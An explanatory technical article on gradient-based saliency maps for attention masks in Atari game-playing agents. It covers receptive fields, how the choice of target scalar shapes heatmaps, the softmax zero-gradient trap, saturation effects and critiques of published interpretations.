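# Gradient heatmaps of attention masks: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and VarGrad

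## Attention masks in game-playing agents

An attention mask is a small grid of non-negative weights inside a neural network. Each weight scales the features that the network has extracted at one location of a processed image, so some regions influence the network's decision more than others. Several reinforcement learning agents that play video games contain such a mask, and researchers use it as a clue to what the agent's choices depend on. Because the grid is far coarser than the screen, they trace the mask back to individual pixels and draw the result as a heatmap, also known as a saliency map. This is an image the size of the input whose brightness shows how strongly each pixel affects a chosen quantity in the network, in this case the mask.

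The practical motive is debugging. Nikulin, Kosch and colleagues, who compared three kinds of heatmap in a project for the third AI Safety Camp (a programme for small research teams) in May 2019, point out that agents sometimes make correct decisions for the wrong reasons and later fail in surprising ways. A high score doesn't reveal this problem, but an accurate picture of what the agent's decisions are based on might.

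### The agent and its input

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation, chooses an action and collects a reward, and training adjusts it to collect more total reward over time. In Atari 2600 games, a common test bed, the observation comes from the screen, the actions are joystick moves and the reward comes from the score. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN, which outputs a Q-value for each possible action. The Q-value estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes that action now. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value.

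Before a screen image reaches the network, software converts it from colour to grey and shrinks it from 210×160 to 84×84 pixels. It then stacks the four most recent frames into one input of 28,224 numbers, because a single frame doesn't show motion. In Pong, for example, one frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual software as keeping two of every four screen images and merging the pair by taking the brighter value at each pixel, so the four frames in one input draw on eight screen images.

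Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, find that the 84×84 grey format still dominates the field. They trace its square shape to the graphics-card code of 2013, which expected square images. Each input pixel stands for nearly five pixels of the original screen, so no heatmap method that works from the network's input can show finer detail.

### Convolution, ReLU and gradients

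The network begins with convolutional layers. Each layer has a set of filters, which are small blocks of learned weights. The computer places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight that covers it, and adds up the products. It then moves the filter by a fixed number of pixels, called the stride, and repeats the calculation. In the first layer of the standard Atari network, a filter covers 8×8 pixels in all four frames and moves with a stride of 4, which gives 20 positions across and 20 down. With 32 filters, the layer produces 32 grids of 20×20 numbers. Together, these grids form a feature map, and the numbers are features.

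A filter applies the same weights at every position, so it can detect a pattern anywhere on the screen. *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (2015) gives the example of a bullet near an alien, which matters in the same way on the left of the screen as on the right. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) lists the remaining layers of the standard network as 64 filters of 4×4 with stride 2, then 64 filters of 3×3 with stride 1, then a fully connected layer, in which every unit draws on every feature. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) between the layers passes positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function like this, the layers together would compute only one large weighted sum.

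The derivative of an output with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the output changes when only that pixel changes. If the derivative is 3, raising the pixel by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.03. The gradient is the list of these derivatives, one for each pixel. Backpropagation computes it in a single pass, whereas estimating it by nudging pixels would require changing each of the 28,224 inputs in turn. The pass starts at the output and works back layer by layer, multiplying by each layer's derivatives according to the chain rule. At a ReLU, that factor is 1 if the ReLU's input was positive and 0 if it was negative, so a unit that the ReLU has switched off passes nothing back.

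Training uses backpropagation to find how an error depends on the network's weights, then changes the weights. To draw a heatmap, we keep the weights fixed and take derivatives with respect to the pixels instead.

### The region-sensitive module

*Learn to Interpret Atari Agents* (Yang, Bai et al., 2019) adds an attention mask, called a region-sensitive module, to Rainbow, a strong successor to DQN. The module sits between the convolutional layers and the layers that compute the Q-values.

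The three convolutional layers produce a 64×7×7 feature map, which is a grid of 49 locations with a list of 64 features at each. Yang and colleagues rescale every list to the same magnitude so that large feature values alone cannot give a location more weight. Two more convolutions follow, with 1×1 filters. Each filter covers a single location, so these layers act as one small network that processes each of the 49 lists separately. The network expands the 64 features to 512 intermediate values, applies the ELU (a relative of the ReLU that flattens negative values out gradually instead of cutting them to zero) and reduces them to one attention score per score map. Yang and colleagues used two score maps in their visual analyses, each a 7×7 grid.

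A score can be any number, positive or negative. Two functions are on offer to turn scores into a mask:

- softmax: weight of cell *i* = exp(score *i*) / sum of exp(score) over all 49 cells
- sigmoid: weight of cell *i* = 1 / (1 + exp(−score *i*))

Under softmax the 49 weights add up to one, so a region can gain weight only if others lose it. The sigmoid maps each score separately to a value between 0 and 1, so all the regions can have high weights at once, or none. Yang and colleagues used the sigmoid for Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest, and softmax for their other five games. They describe both kinds of mask as probability distributions, but strictly only the softmax masks are.

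The last step multiplies the features by the masks. Write I for the feature map and P₁ and P₂ for the two masks; the decision layers then receive

F = P₁ · I + P₂ · I

where the weight at each location multiplies all 64 features there. No one labels the important regions. The masks learn from the game reward alone, along with the rest of the network.

The formula implies that F = (P₁ + P₂) · I, so the decision layers receive the features scaled by the sum of the masks and cannot access either mask separately. The masks can still specialise. In the racing game Enduro, Yang and colleagues found that one stayed on the player's car while the other moved over the road ahead. But the architecture does not let the agent use them for separate purposes, so describing them as two "gazes" may be misleading.

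The module does not seem to make the agent play worse. The agent with the module beat the paper's own rerun of Rainbow in seven of eight games and matched it in Pong, where both scored close to the maximum. The most striking gain, 555% in Space Invaders, is due more to the rerun's low score than to the module. The rerun scored about 3,000 points, while the published Rainbow scored almost 18,800. The gain over the published score is 5%.

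Today, "attention" usually refers to the mechanism in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer derives a query, a key and a value from each position, compares each query with all the keys, and uses the matches to form a weighted average of the values. The region-sensitive module has no queries or keys. It scores each location from the features at that location and scales those features in place.

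### What one cell of the mask depends on

The mask's 49 cells do not correspond to a 7×7 division of the square screen, as their receptive fields show. A cell's receptive field is the patch of input pixels that can affect it. Trumpp and colleagues give the standard rule for calculating its width, working forwards from the input. The calculation starts from a single input pixel, with a field of 1 and a spacing of 1. Each layer widens the field by (kernel − 1) × spacing, where the kernel is the width of the filter and the spacing is the distance in input pixels between neighbouring cells of the previous layer. The layer then multiplies the spacing by its stride.

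| Layer | Kernel | Stride | Grid | Receptive field (pixels across) | Spacing (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 8 | 4 | 20×20 | 1 + 7×1 = 8 | 4 |
| Second convolution | 4 | 2 | 9×9 | 8 + 3×4 = 20 | 8 |
| Third convolution | 3 | 1 | 7×7 | 20 + 2×8 = 36 | 8 |
| Score layers (two) | 1 | 1 | 7×7 | 36 + 0 = 36 | 8 |

Each attention score, and each cell of a sigmoid mask, depends on up to 36×36 pixels in the same position in all four frames. That is 1,296 of the 7,056 pixels in a frame, or about 18%. Yang and colleagues add a one-pixel border of zeros around the input, which shifts every patch by a pixel and trims the ones along the top and left edges. Every cell of a softmax mask depends to some degree on the whole frame, because softmax divides each weight by a sum over all 49 scores.

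Stretching the mask over the 84×84 screen turns each cell into a block 12 pixels wide, which covers a ninth of the area that the cell depends on. The block is also often in the wrong place. For the cell in the top left corner, the centre of the block lies 6 pixels from the top and left edges, while the centre of the receptive field lies about 18 pixels from them, an error of one whole block both across and down. The error shrinks to almost nothing in the middle of the screen and grows again towards the other edges. A stretched mask therefore shifts everything outwards, and a bright corner may be caused by an object one block further in. Yang and colleagues tried this kind of overlay and judged its localisation highly inaccurate.

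The receptive fields also overlap heavily. Neighbouring cells lie 8 pixels apart and share 28 of their 36 columns. A pixel near the centre of the screen falls within the fields of up to 25 of the 49 cells, while one in the extreme corner falls within only one. A single small object, such as the ball in Breakout, can thus raise the scores of many cells. A low weight on one cell also doesn't hide the object from the decision layers, because the features of neighbouring cells may carry the same information. Nine evenly spread active cells are enough for a mask to cover practically the entire frame. For this reason, Nikulin, Kosch and colleagues warned that a small but diffuse mask defeats the purpose of having one.

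This is, if anything, a favourable case. For Impala, a deeper network that many newer agents use, Trumpp and colleagues calculate that a cell in the final feature map has a receptive field 141 pixels across. The network's standard frame in their benchmark is 64 pixels wide, so the receptive field doesn't rule out any pixel as an influence on the cell.

In the standard Atari network, the receptive field does narrow the search for what a unit responds to. In *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018) took a unit in the third convolutional layer of an agent trained on Seaquest, collected the moments when it responded most strongly, and cut out the patch of screen in its receptive field. The patches contained submarines. This method works when one can compare many examples to find what they have in common. In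 a single frame, the patch around a cell might contain a submarine, a diver and empty water, and its outline doesn't show which of them mattered.

### Which pixels produced the mask?

A receptive field depends only on the architecture, so it is the same before and after training and on every frame. The pixels that produced a particular mask also depend on the learned weights and the current frame, and finding them requires propagating a signal back through the network. Yang and colleagues did this for only the highest score in each map. Nikulin, Kosch and colleagues rebuilt the agent and compared three methods that trace back from the attention layer to the pixels. All three need a target scalar, a single number computed from the attention scores or the mask, because this kind of gradient measures how one number changes with many inputs.

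The plain gradient, or Simonyan's method, is the derivative of the target scalar with respect to each pixel, evaluated at the unaltered image. SmoothGrad adds separate Gaussian noise to each of several copies of the image and averages their plain gradients. VarGrad takes the variance of those gradients at each pixel.

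## Backpropagating an attention mask to the pixels

Nikulin, Kosch and colleagues describe their heatmaps as the result of "backpropagating the attention tensor through the network" (a tensor is a grid of numbers). This description leaves out how the mask's 49 numbers are combined into a single target scalar, which must happen before backpropagation. Different ways of combining them give different heatmaps for the same mask and frame, and one very easy choice gives no heatmap at all.

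The Jacobian describes how every pixel affects every cell of the mask. It is a table with 49 rows, one for each cell, and 28,224 columns, one for each number in the four-frame input. Each of its 1,382,976 entries is the derivative of one cell with respect to one pixel. Reshaping a row to match the input gives the heatmap for that cell.

No single backward pass returns this table. Margossian (2018), in *A Review of Automatic Differentiation and its Efficient Implementation*, explains that a backward pass starts from a list of coefficients, one for each output. It returns the rows of the Jacobian multiplied by those coefficients and added together:

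gradient = c₁ × (row 1) + c₂ × (row 2) + … + c₄₉ × (row 49)

Setting the coefficient to 1 for one cell and 0 for the rest gives that cell's row of the Jacobian, so 49 passes recover all of it. Each pass takes at most about four times as much arithmetic as running the network forwards, so computing the full Jacobian is practical. But it gives 49 heatmaps for every input, too many to follow in a video of a game. To draw one heatmap, researchers have to choose the coefficients, which they can do by choosing a target scalar.

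### Choosing the target scalar

The narrowest choice is a single cell, which suits a specific question, such as why the cell over the paddle has a high weight. If the target is the cell's score, the heatmap stays inside that cell's 36×36 window, so at most 5,184 of the 28,224 derivatives can differ from zero.

Yang and colleagues pick the cell automatically by taking the largest score. The derivative of a maximum is the derivative of the largest score alone, so the other 48 scores have no effect on the heatmap, however close they are to the largest. If the two highest-scoring cells are at opposite ends of the screen and swap ranks, the heatmap jumps from one end to the other even though the mask has hardly changed.

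Adding up all the cells avoids the jumps, but every coefficient is then 1, so a cell with a negligible weight counts as much as the strongest one. The sum is also the default in TensorFlow, the software library in which Nikulin, Kosch and colleagues rebuilt the agent. According to its documentation, the gradient function differentiates the sum when it receives a whole grid, such as the mask, and uses coefficients of 1 unless the user supplies others.

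The user can also supply the mask itself as the list of coefficients, so that each cell's row counts in proportion to the cell's weight. Write a₁ to a₄₉ for the weights in the mask. The derivative of ½a² is a times the derivative of a, so this choice gives the gradient of

½ (a₁² + a₂² + … + a₄₉²)

which is half the squared length of the mask. Strong cells dominate the heatmap, but no cell drops out completely just because another one overtook it.

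Nikulin, Kosch and colleagues do not specify their target scalar. In *Free-Lunch Saliency*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues refer only to the gradient of "some function of attention activations", which they call extremely noisy. Both results are hard to reproduce because the choice of function can determine which pixels appear in the heatmap.

### The backward pass, layer by layer

Once we have the coefficients, the rest of the calculation follows a fixed rule for each type of layer. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gives these rules for an image classifier, and they also apply to an agent.

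For a convolution, the backward pass is another convolution with the filter flipped. A one-dimensional case shows why. Suppose a filter with the weights (2, 5, −1) slides along a row of pixels one step at a time. Pixel 3 contributes to three outputs. It is the last pixel under the filter for the first output, the middle one for the second and the leading one for the third. If the gradients at those outputs are g₁, g₂ and g₃, then

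gradient at pixel 3 = −1 × g₁ + 5 × g₂ + 2 × g₃

The weights now appear in reverse order. In two dimensions, the filter flips both left to right and top to bottom. With a stride larger than 1, neighbouring outputs lie more than one input apart, so backpropagation first inserts zeros between their gradients, three for a stride of 4, and then applies the flipped filter.

A ReLU passes the gradient back only where its input on the forward pass was positive. Which inputs are positive depends on the frame, so one network with fixed weights produces a different gradient for each image. At an input of exactly zero, the function has no ordinary derivative. The generalised definition in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) allows any value from 0 to 1 there, and the rule that Simonyan and colleagues give amounts to choosing 0.

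Simonyan and colleagues showed that an older technique, the deconvolutional network, differs from backpropagation only at this gate. The deconvolutional network blocks the backward signal wherever that signal is negative, regardless of the ReLU's input.

Yang and colleagues' agent has two operations between the attention scores and the pixels that these rules do not cover. One is the ELU inside the region-sensitive module. Its derivative is 1 for positive inputs and exp(input) for negative ones, so it shrinks the gradient gradually as the input becomes more negative. The other is the rescaling of the feature lists just before the module. Doubling all 64 features at a location leaves the rescaled list unchanged, so the backward pass removes the part of the gradient that points along the original list. It then divides the rest by that list's Euclidean length.

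Starting from one attention score, the signal spreads as follows:

| Going back through | Effect on the signal | Area reached |
|---|---|---|
| Two 1×1 convolutions, with the ELU between them | Multiplies by the filter weights and the ELU's derivative | One location |
| Rescaling of the 64 features | Removes the part along the feature list, divides by the list's length | One location |
| Third convolution | Applies flipped 3×3 filters | 3×3 of the 9×9 grid |
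| ReLU and second convolution | Gates, then applies flipped 4×4 filters with stride 2 | 8×8 of the 20×20 grid |
| ReLU and first convolution | Gates, then applies flipped 8×8 filters with stride 4 | 36×36 pixels in each frame |

The last column is the receptive field calculation run in reverse. Within the window, the filter weights and the open gates determine which pixels get large values.

The division by length may be one source of the noise in these heatmaps. If the features at a location are weak, the backward pass divides by a small number and the gradient grows. A patch of empty background could then look brighter than an object with strong features, just because a small change makes a large difference to weak features.

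### Merging four frames into one picture

The backward pass produces four derivatives for each screen position, one per frame, and each can be positive or negative. A heatmap can show only one brightness per position. Simonyan and colleagues had the same problem with the colour channels of photographs, and kept the largest absolute value across the channels. Yang and colleagues also take absolute values, but they keep only the most recent frame and rescale the result to between 0 and 1.

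Suppose a pixel has the derivatives −0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, from the oldest frame to the newest. Keeping the largest absolute value gives 0.4, keeping the newest frame gives 0.2, and adding all four with their signs gives 0. The 0 is correct in the sense that brightening the pixel equally in all four frames would leave the target unchanged. But the target does respond to change at that spot, so in a game that depends on movement, a heatmap of signed sums would leave out some of the most relevant pixels.

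The other two options also have drawbacks. A heatmap of the newest frame omits a ball's earlier positions, which indicate its direction. Taking the largest value keeps these positions, but they show up as bright spots on empty background when the heatmap is laid over the newest frame. Drawing four separate heatmaps avoids this problem but takes up four times the space.

Taking absolute values also removes the direction of the effect, so a pixel that would raise the target if it became brighter looks the same as one that would lower it.

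### The softmax trap

The weights of a softmax mask always add up to one, regardless of the pixels. If the target scalar is the sum of these weights, it is constant, so its gradient is exactly zero at every pixel of every frame, whether or not the agent is trained.

The derivatives of softmax show how this comes about. Write s for the scores and a for the mask:

- effect of a score on its own cell: ∂aⱼ/∂sⱼ = aⱼ(1 − aⱼ)
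- effect of a score on another cell: ∂aᵢ/∂sⱼ = −aᵢaⱼ

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) gives a full table of these derivatives. As score j rises, the weight of cell j grows at the rate aⱼ(1 − aⱼ). The other cells together hold 1 − aⱼ of the weight, so they lose weight at a combined rate of aⱼ(1 − aⱼ), and the total change is zero. *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points* (2026) extends the proof to any input that acts through the scores.

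The trap extends beyond the plain sum. For an arbitrary list of coefficients c, the signal that gets through the softmax to score j is

aⱼ × (cⱼ − c̄), where c̄ = c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + … + c₄₉a₄₉

*Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) derives this formula for attention in transformers, and it holds for any softmax. The term c̄ is the average coefficient, weighted by the mask, so only differences between coefficients matter. The strongest cell and the other 48 cells combined have the same heatmap once the signs are removed, because any increase in one is an equal decrease in the other.

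Weighting the mask by itself helps only in part. The gradient at score j becomes aⱼ × (aⱼ − the sum of all the squared weights). For a perfectly even mask, each weight and the sum of the squares are both 1/49, so the gradient is again zero. This weighting is equivalent to backpropagating half the mask's squared length, which measures how concentrated a softmax mask is. The heatmap therefore shows which pixels would concentrate the mask or spread it out if they changed, and it is nearly blank for an agent with a diffuse mask.

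In practice the trap may be hard to notice. In 32-bit arithmetic, the weights often add up to one only to about seven decimal places. Code that evaluates the formula above then sends back that rounding error times aⱼ instead of zero. The resulting derivatives are tiny, but rescaling the heatmap to run from 0 to 1 gives it full contrast. The picture will even look plausible, because the error is the same for all cells and so the heatmap shows the pattern of the score gradients, each multiplied by its cell's weight.

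That pattern is a reasonable heatmap, and the user can compute it deliberately by passing the scores to the gradient function with the mask as the coefficients. This is equivalent to differentiating the logarithm of the softmax denominator, log(exp s₁ + … + exp s₄₉), because its derivative with respect to each score is that cell's weight in the mask.

Transformer attention has the same property, because softmax makes each row of its weights add up to one. Summing a row, or the whole attention matrix, gives a constant, so the heatmap is blank. The problem also arises in training. Lu (2026), in *Mean Mode Screaming*, studied image generators with hundreds of transformer layers, some of which suddenly stopped learning. When all the positions carry the same value, how attention divides its weight among them doesn't affect the output. The training signal then has equal coefficients along the row,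 so softmax cancels it. In one 400-layer network, the gradients for the queries and keys, which determine the attention scores, fell by a factor of roughly 10,000.

### Saturation in sigmoid and SoftPlus masks

A sigmoid mask avoids this problem because each cell depends only on its own score, so the total can change. But its derivative is also a(1 − a), which distorts the heatmap in a different way. The derivative peaks at 0.25, when the cell's weight is one half. At a score of 5, the weight is 0.993 and the derivative is only 0.0066. If the target is the sum of the mask, a cell that is half on contributes about 38 times as much per unit of score gradient as one that is almost fully on, so the heatmap emphasises cells with weights near one half.

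*Free-Lunch Saliency* computes its mask with SoftPlus, log(1 + exp(s)), where s is a cell's score. The derivative of SoftPlus is the sigmoid of the score, which approaches 1 for large scores. A cell with a high weight therefore passes back nearly its full gradient, while a cell with a weight near zero passes back almost nothing. This makes SoftPlus more convenient for drawing heatmaps.

Softmax can also saturate, but a concentrated mask is not necessarily saturated. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (Emadi, 2026) calculates the most weight that a small change in the scores can move between cells. If the strongest cell holds a share 1 − κ of the weight, with κ at most one half, this sensitivity is 4κ(1 − κ) on a scale from 0 to 1. It is 0.004 when that cell holds 99.9% of the weight, but reaches the maximum of 1 when two cells hold half each, even though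 the mask is still highly concentrated. Emadi also tracked language models with 774 million parameters early in training. Their attention became much more concentrated, yet at least half of the sampled rows in each layer stayed close to maximum sensitivity.

Nikulin, Kosch and colleagues trained some of their agents with a penalty on diffuse masks, which can make the gradient through a softmax almost disappear. This happens if the penalty leaves one dominant cell, but not if it leaves two equal peaks.

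### A worked example with four pixels

A toy network makes the differences concrete. The image has four pixels with the values (1, 2, 0, 1), and the mask has two cells with the scores

- s₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃) = 3
- s₂ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃) = 1

The first cell's window covers pixels 1 to 3, and the second's covers pixels 3 and 4. Softmax turns the scores into the mask (0.881, 0.119). Both ReLU inputs are positive, so the ReLUs pass the gradient through unchanged. The gradient of s₁ is (1, 1, −1, 0), and that of s₂ is (0, 0, −1, 1).

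The gradient of the first mask cell combines the two. Its own score has the derivative 0.881 × 0.119 = 0.105, and the rival score has the derivative −0.105, so

gradient of a₁ = 0.105 × [(1, 1, −1, 0) − (0, 0, −1, 1)] = 0.105 × (1, 1, 0, −1)

Pixel 3 has a gradient of zero, although it lies in the first cell's window and affects the first score as strongly as pixels 1 and 2 do. Raising it by 0.1 lowers both scores by 0.1, and softmax depends only on the difference between them, so the mask stays the same. Pixel 4 has a nonzero gradient, although it lies outside that window. Raising it by 0.1 increases the other score to 1.1, which reduces the first cell's weight from 0.881 to 0.870.

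Other target scalars give other pictures of the same four pixels:

| Target scalar | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest score (s₁) | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Sum of the scores | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Scores weighted by the softmax mask | 0.881 | 0.881 | −1 | 0.119 |
| First cell of the softmax mask | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0 | −0.105 |
| Half the squared length of the softmax mask | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0 | −0.080 |
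| Sum of the softmax mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of a sigmoid mask | 0.045 | 0.045 | −0.242 | 0.197 |

Pixel 3 is the brightest pixel in some rows and invisible in others. In the last row, the sigmoid would give the first cell a weight of 0.953 and the second 0.731, but pixel 4 is still more than four times as bright as pixel 1 because the first cell is closer to saturation.

Simonyan and colleagues avoided softmax outputs for a related reason. To generate images that a classifier would assign to a given class, they maximised the class's score instead of its softmax probability, which can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. They also tried maximising the probability and found the images less clear.

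For an attention mask, the choice between the score and the mask cell is less one-sided. The decision layers receive features scaled by the mask, not the scores. Small changes to pixel 3 have no influence on how this agent divides its attention, yet a heatmap of the score shows that pixel at full brightness. The score is the better target for finding out what a cell responds to, while the mask cell is better for finding out what draws weight towards one region and away from others, provided readers know that a bright pixel may belong to a competing region.

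### What a mask heatmap explains

A heatmap of the mask shows which pixels would alter the mask if they changed slightly. These can be completely different from the pixels the agent is attending to, although people easily read the heatmap as a picture of the agent's attention.

If the pixels in the example are instead (4, 6, 0, 1), pixels 1 and 2 form a bright object. The scores are now 10 and 1, and the first cell holds 99.99% of the weight. The derivative of that weight with respect to either pixel 1 or pixel 2 is only 0.00012. Based on the gradient, erasing the object should lower the weight by about 0.001, but erasing it actually drops the first score to 0 and the weight to 0.27. The strong attention is due entirely to the object, yet the object's gradient is close to zero because the weight is already near its maximum of 1.

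Rescaling each heatmap to run from 0 to 1 makes this worse. The heatmap for these pixels has the same pattern as before, (1, 1, 0, −1), but its values are about 850 times smaller. After rescaling, the two heatmaps are identical. Printing the largest raw derivative beside each one would at least reveal the difference.

The link from the mask to the agent's action is weaker still. The decision layers receive F = P · I, where I is the feature map and P is the sum of the masks. When a pixel changes slightly, both factors can change:

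change in F = P × (change in I) + (change in P) × I

Emadi makes the same split for transformers, between pathways through the values and through the attention weights. A mask heatmap follows only the change in P and omits the change in the features, which carry most of the information about the game to the decision layers. An agent playing Pong might give the ball's location a high weight whichever way the ball is moving, and choose between up and down using features that encode the ball's direction. The pixels that determine the direction could then be dark on the mask heatmap even though the action depends on them.

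Yang and colleagues go further than this allows when they describe the region with the highest weight as the one that contributes most to the Q-values. Their rescaling step partly supports the claim, because it gives every location a feature vector of the same length, so the mask alone sets how large each vector is when it reaches the decision layers. But if the weights in those layers are near zero for the features at some location, even a mask value of 0.99 there has little or no effect on the action. To find the pixels that affect a decision, one would take a Q-value, or the difference between the Q-values of two actions, as the target scalar and let the gradient flow through both the features and the mask.

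## The plain gradient

Simonyan and colleagues derived their heatmap from the simplest kind of image classifier, in which the score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixels:

S(I) = w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + … + b

Here I is the image as a list of pixel values, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. If w₁ is 3 and w₂ is −0.5, a change in the first pixel moves the score six times as much as an equal change in the second. The absolute values of the weights therefore rank the pixels by importance.

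A deep network has no such list, but near any one image I₀ it behaves almost as though it did. The first-order Taylor expansion approximates the score by a linear function with the same value and the same slopes at I₀:

S(I) ≈ S(I₀) + w · (I − I₀), where w is the gradient of S at I₀

One backward pass gives the gradient w for every pixel. Simonyan and colleagues then take absolute values and keep the largest of each pixel's three colour channels. The brightest pixels are those where a small change affects the score most. The linear approximation holds only for changes too small to switch many of the network's ReLUs on or off.

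Simonyan and colleagues expect the pixels with large derivatives to lie on the object, but they do not derive this. A derivative measures how changing a pixel would affect the output, not how much the pixel contributes at its present value. In the linear classifier that contribution is wᵢIᵢ, so some later methods multiply the gradient by the image. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out that if black has the value 0, a black ball on a white background can then never show up. On an Atari screen with a black background, the multiplication would blank out the whole background, however strongly the network responds to it.

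S is the score before softmax. Simonyan and colleagues also used this score to generate images, because it keeps the other classes out of the result. If S were a probability, the dog's heatmap for a photograph of a dog beside a cat could highlight the cat's pixels, because they lower the dog's probability.

Simonyan and colleagues computed a heatmap for each of ten cropped and mirrored versions of a photograph and averaged them, so the heatmaps in their paper are probably smoother than a single backward pass would give. This averaging is less suitable for a game-playing agent, because the agent trains only on the full, unmirrored screen.

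### The localisation test of 2013

To test whether the bright pixels fall on the object, Simonyan and colleagues entered the ILSVRC-2013 localisation challenge, an image-recognition contest in which programs had to draw a box around the object. Their network had learned from class labels, without any boxes. To get a box from a heatmap, they took the brightest 5% of pixels as a sample of the object's colours and the dimmest 30% as a sample of the background's. A standard segmentation program used these samples to separate foreground from background, and they drew the box around the largest connected piece of foreground. They repeated this for the network's five most likely classes.

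The method had a top-5 error of 46.4%, the share of test photographs for which none of its five answers was acceptable. The winner, which did learn from boxes, had an error of 29.9%. The group's entry from the previous year, which also learned from boxes but used older techniques, had an error of 50.0%.

Some of the 46.4% error is due to the classifier, whose five guesses did not include the correct class for 17.7% of the validation photographs. Some of the success is due to the segmentation program, which needs only a rough hint about where the object is. The result is good evidence that bright pixels tend to fall on the object in photographs, but it provides little evidence about objects a few pixels wide, such as the ball in Breakout.

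### How a gradient becomes a square

Yang and colleagues applied the method to the largest attention score in each score map. They tried two ways of overlaying the rescaled heatmap on the game frame. The first multiplies the frame by the heatmap, so pixels with small derivatives fade out. The second sets every non-zero heatmap pixel to 1 before multiplying, so each pixel of the frame is either fully visible or black. They found the first version "fuzzy and rugged" and used the second in their analyses.

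Setting every non-zero pixel to 1 discards the size of the derivative, which is the only thing that distinguishes pixels within the cell's window. The derivative is always zero outside this 36×36 window and almost never exactly zero inside it. A pixel away from the window's edges feeds 128 units in the first layer (32 filters at four overlapping positions), and its derivative is zero only if no gradient flows back through any of them or their contributions cancel exactly. The resulting image is therefore nearly a solid square covering the cell's receptive field.

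The square can be in only 49 places, and anyone who knows which cell has the highest score can draw it without computing a gradient. In *Free-Lunch Saliency*, Nikulin and colleagues list the method as a Jacobian, while Nikulin, Kosch and colleagues describe it as drawing the receptive field of the most active attention neuron and call the heatmaps "fairly crude". Both descriptions are correct, because the calculation is a Jacobian and the resulting picture shows the receptive field.

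Yang and colleagues wrote in the first version of their paper (December 2018) that both displays locate the salient object accurately. In a later version, they conceded that the visualisation covers a large area and "cannot precisely pinpoint individual objects". On the original 210×160 screen, the square becomes a rectangle 90 pixels high and about 69 wide.

### Reading a game through the square

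Yang and colleagues nevertheless draw detailed conclusions from these squares. In Enduro, the player has to pass a set number of cars each day, and a counter at the bottom of the screen shows how many remain. For most of the day, the square from one score map moves over the traffic ahead. When 13 cars remain, it shifts to the counter, and Yang and colleagues infer that the agent is counting down to victory. In fog, the same square moves off the road to empty fields, and the agent sometimes hits other cars. They suggest that the agent crashes because it has trouble locating the cars ahead.

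The squares support the claim that the highest-scoring cell moved from the road to the bottom of the screen, but they don't show that the number on the counter caused the move. A square that reaches the bottom edge covers about 43% of the screen's height, so it contains much more than the counter. Only the discarded derivatives could indicate which part of the square raised the score.

The two readings also conflict, because the square leaves the traffic both during the countdown, when Yang and colleagues never observed a collision, and in fog, where collisions follow. Leaving the traffic therefore cannot explain the collisions by itself. Fog hides the distant cars and leaves only the tail lights of the near ones visible, which might explain both the square's movement and the collisions.

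In Ms. Pac-Man, one square follows the character into a tunnel to the opposite side of the maze, while the other is already at the exit. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign of planning. The squares are far enough apart to trust the separation, even at this resolution. But the agent uses the tunnels to collect rewards on the other side, so the second square may only mark where the rewards are.

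In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen reviewed how researchers use saliency maps of reinforcement learning agents and found that the resulting explanations are often unfalsifiable and can be highly subjective. The countdown reading can at least be tested, by changing the counter from 13 to 40 in an otherwise identical frame and checking whether the highest-scoring cell moves back to the road.

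### Why the raw map is speckled

Keeping the size of the derivatives would restore the missing detail, but raw gradient maps are noisy, with bright and dark pixels alternating within areas that look uniform to a person.

One suspected cause is the way ReLUs switch on and off. Take a score that depends on a single pixel x through two of them:

s = 4 × ReLU(x − 0.500) − 4 × ReLU(x − 0.504)

The derivative is 4 at x = 0.502, where only the first ReLU is on, and 0 at x = 0.506, where both are on. These pixel values differ by about one step on the usual scale of 256 greys, and the score rises only from 0.008 to 0.016, but the pixel goes from bright to black on the heatmap. In the Atari network, a single attention score depends on 2,048 ReLUs after the first convolution and 576 after the second, each with its own switching point.

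Smilkov and colleagues demonstrated the effect in an image classifier. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to a photograph and tracked the derivative with respect to one pixel along the straight line from the original to the noisy copy. The two images look the same to a person, and the network classified every image along the line correctly, but the pixel's derivatives for red, green and blue still swung widely. Smilkov and colleagues plotted them as a fraction of the largest derivative in the whole image, so the swings were not just large relative changes in a negligible number. The plot covers only one pixel of one photograph, so it doesn't show how common such swings are.

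The plot also shows one pixel across many images, whereas speckle is a difference between neighbouring pixels in one image. Speckle can occur without any fluctuation across images. For example, a linear classifier with irregular weights has a speckled heatmap that is the same for every image. Smilkov and colleagues call it a conjecture that fluctuating derivatives cause the speckle, and ask for further evidence. Averaging over noisy copies of the image can remove only the part of the speckle that fluctuates.

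The fluctuations are worse in deeper networks. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) fed 256 evenly spaced numbers to untrained ReLU networks with one input and one output, and recorded the derivative at each number. With one hidden layer, neighbouring derivatives were similar. With 24 layers, the derivatives looked like white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated. According to their analysis, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs halves with every layer, which leaves less than one part in 16 million after 24 layers. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, slow the decline considerably.

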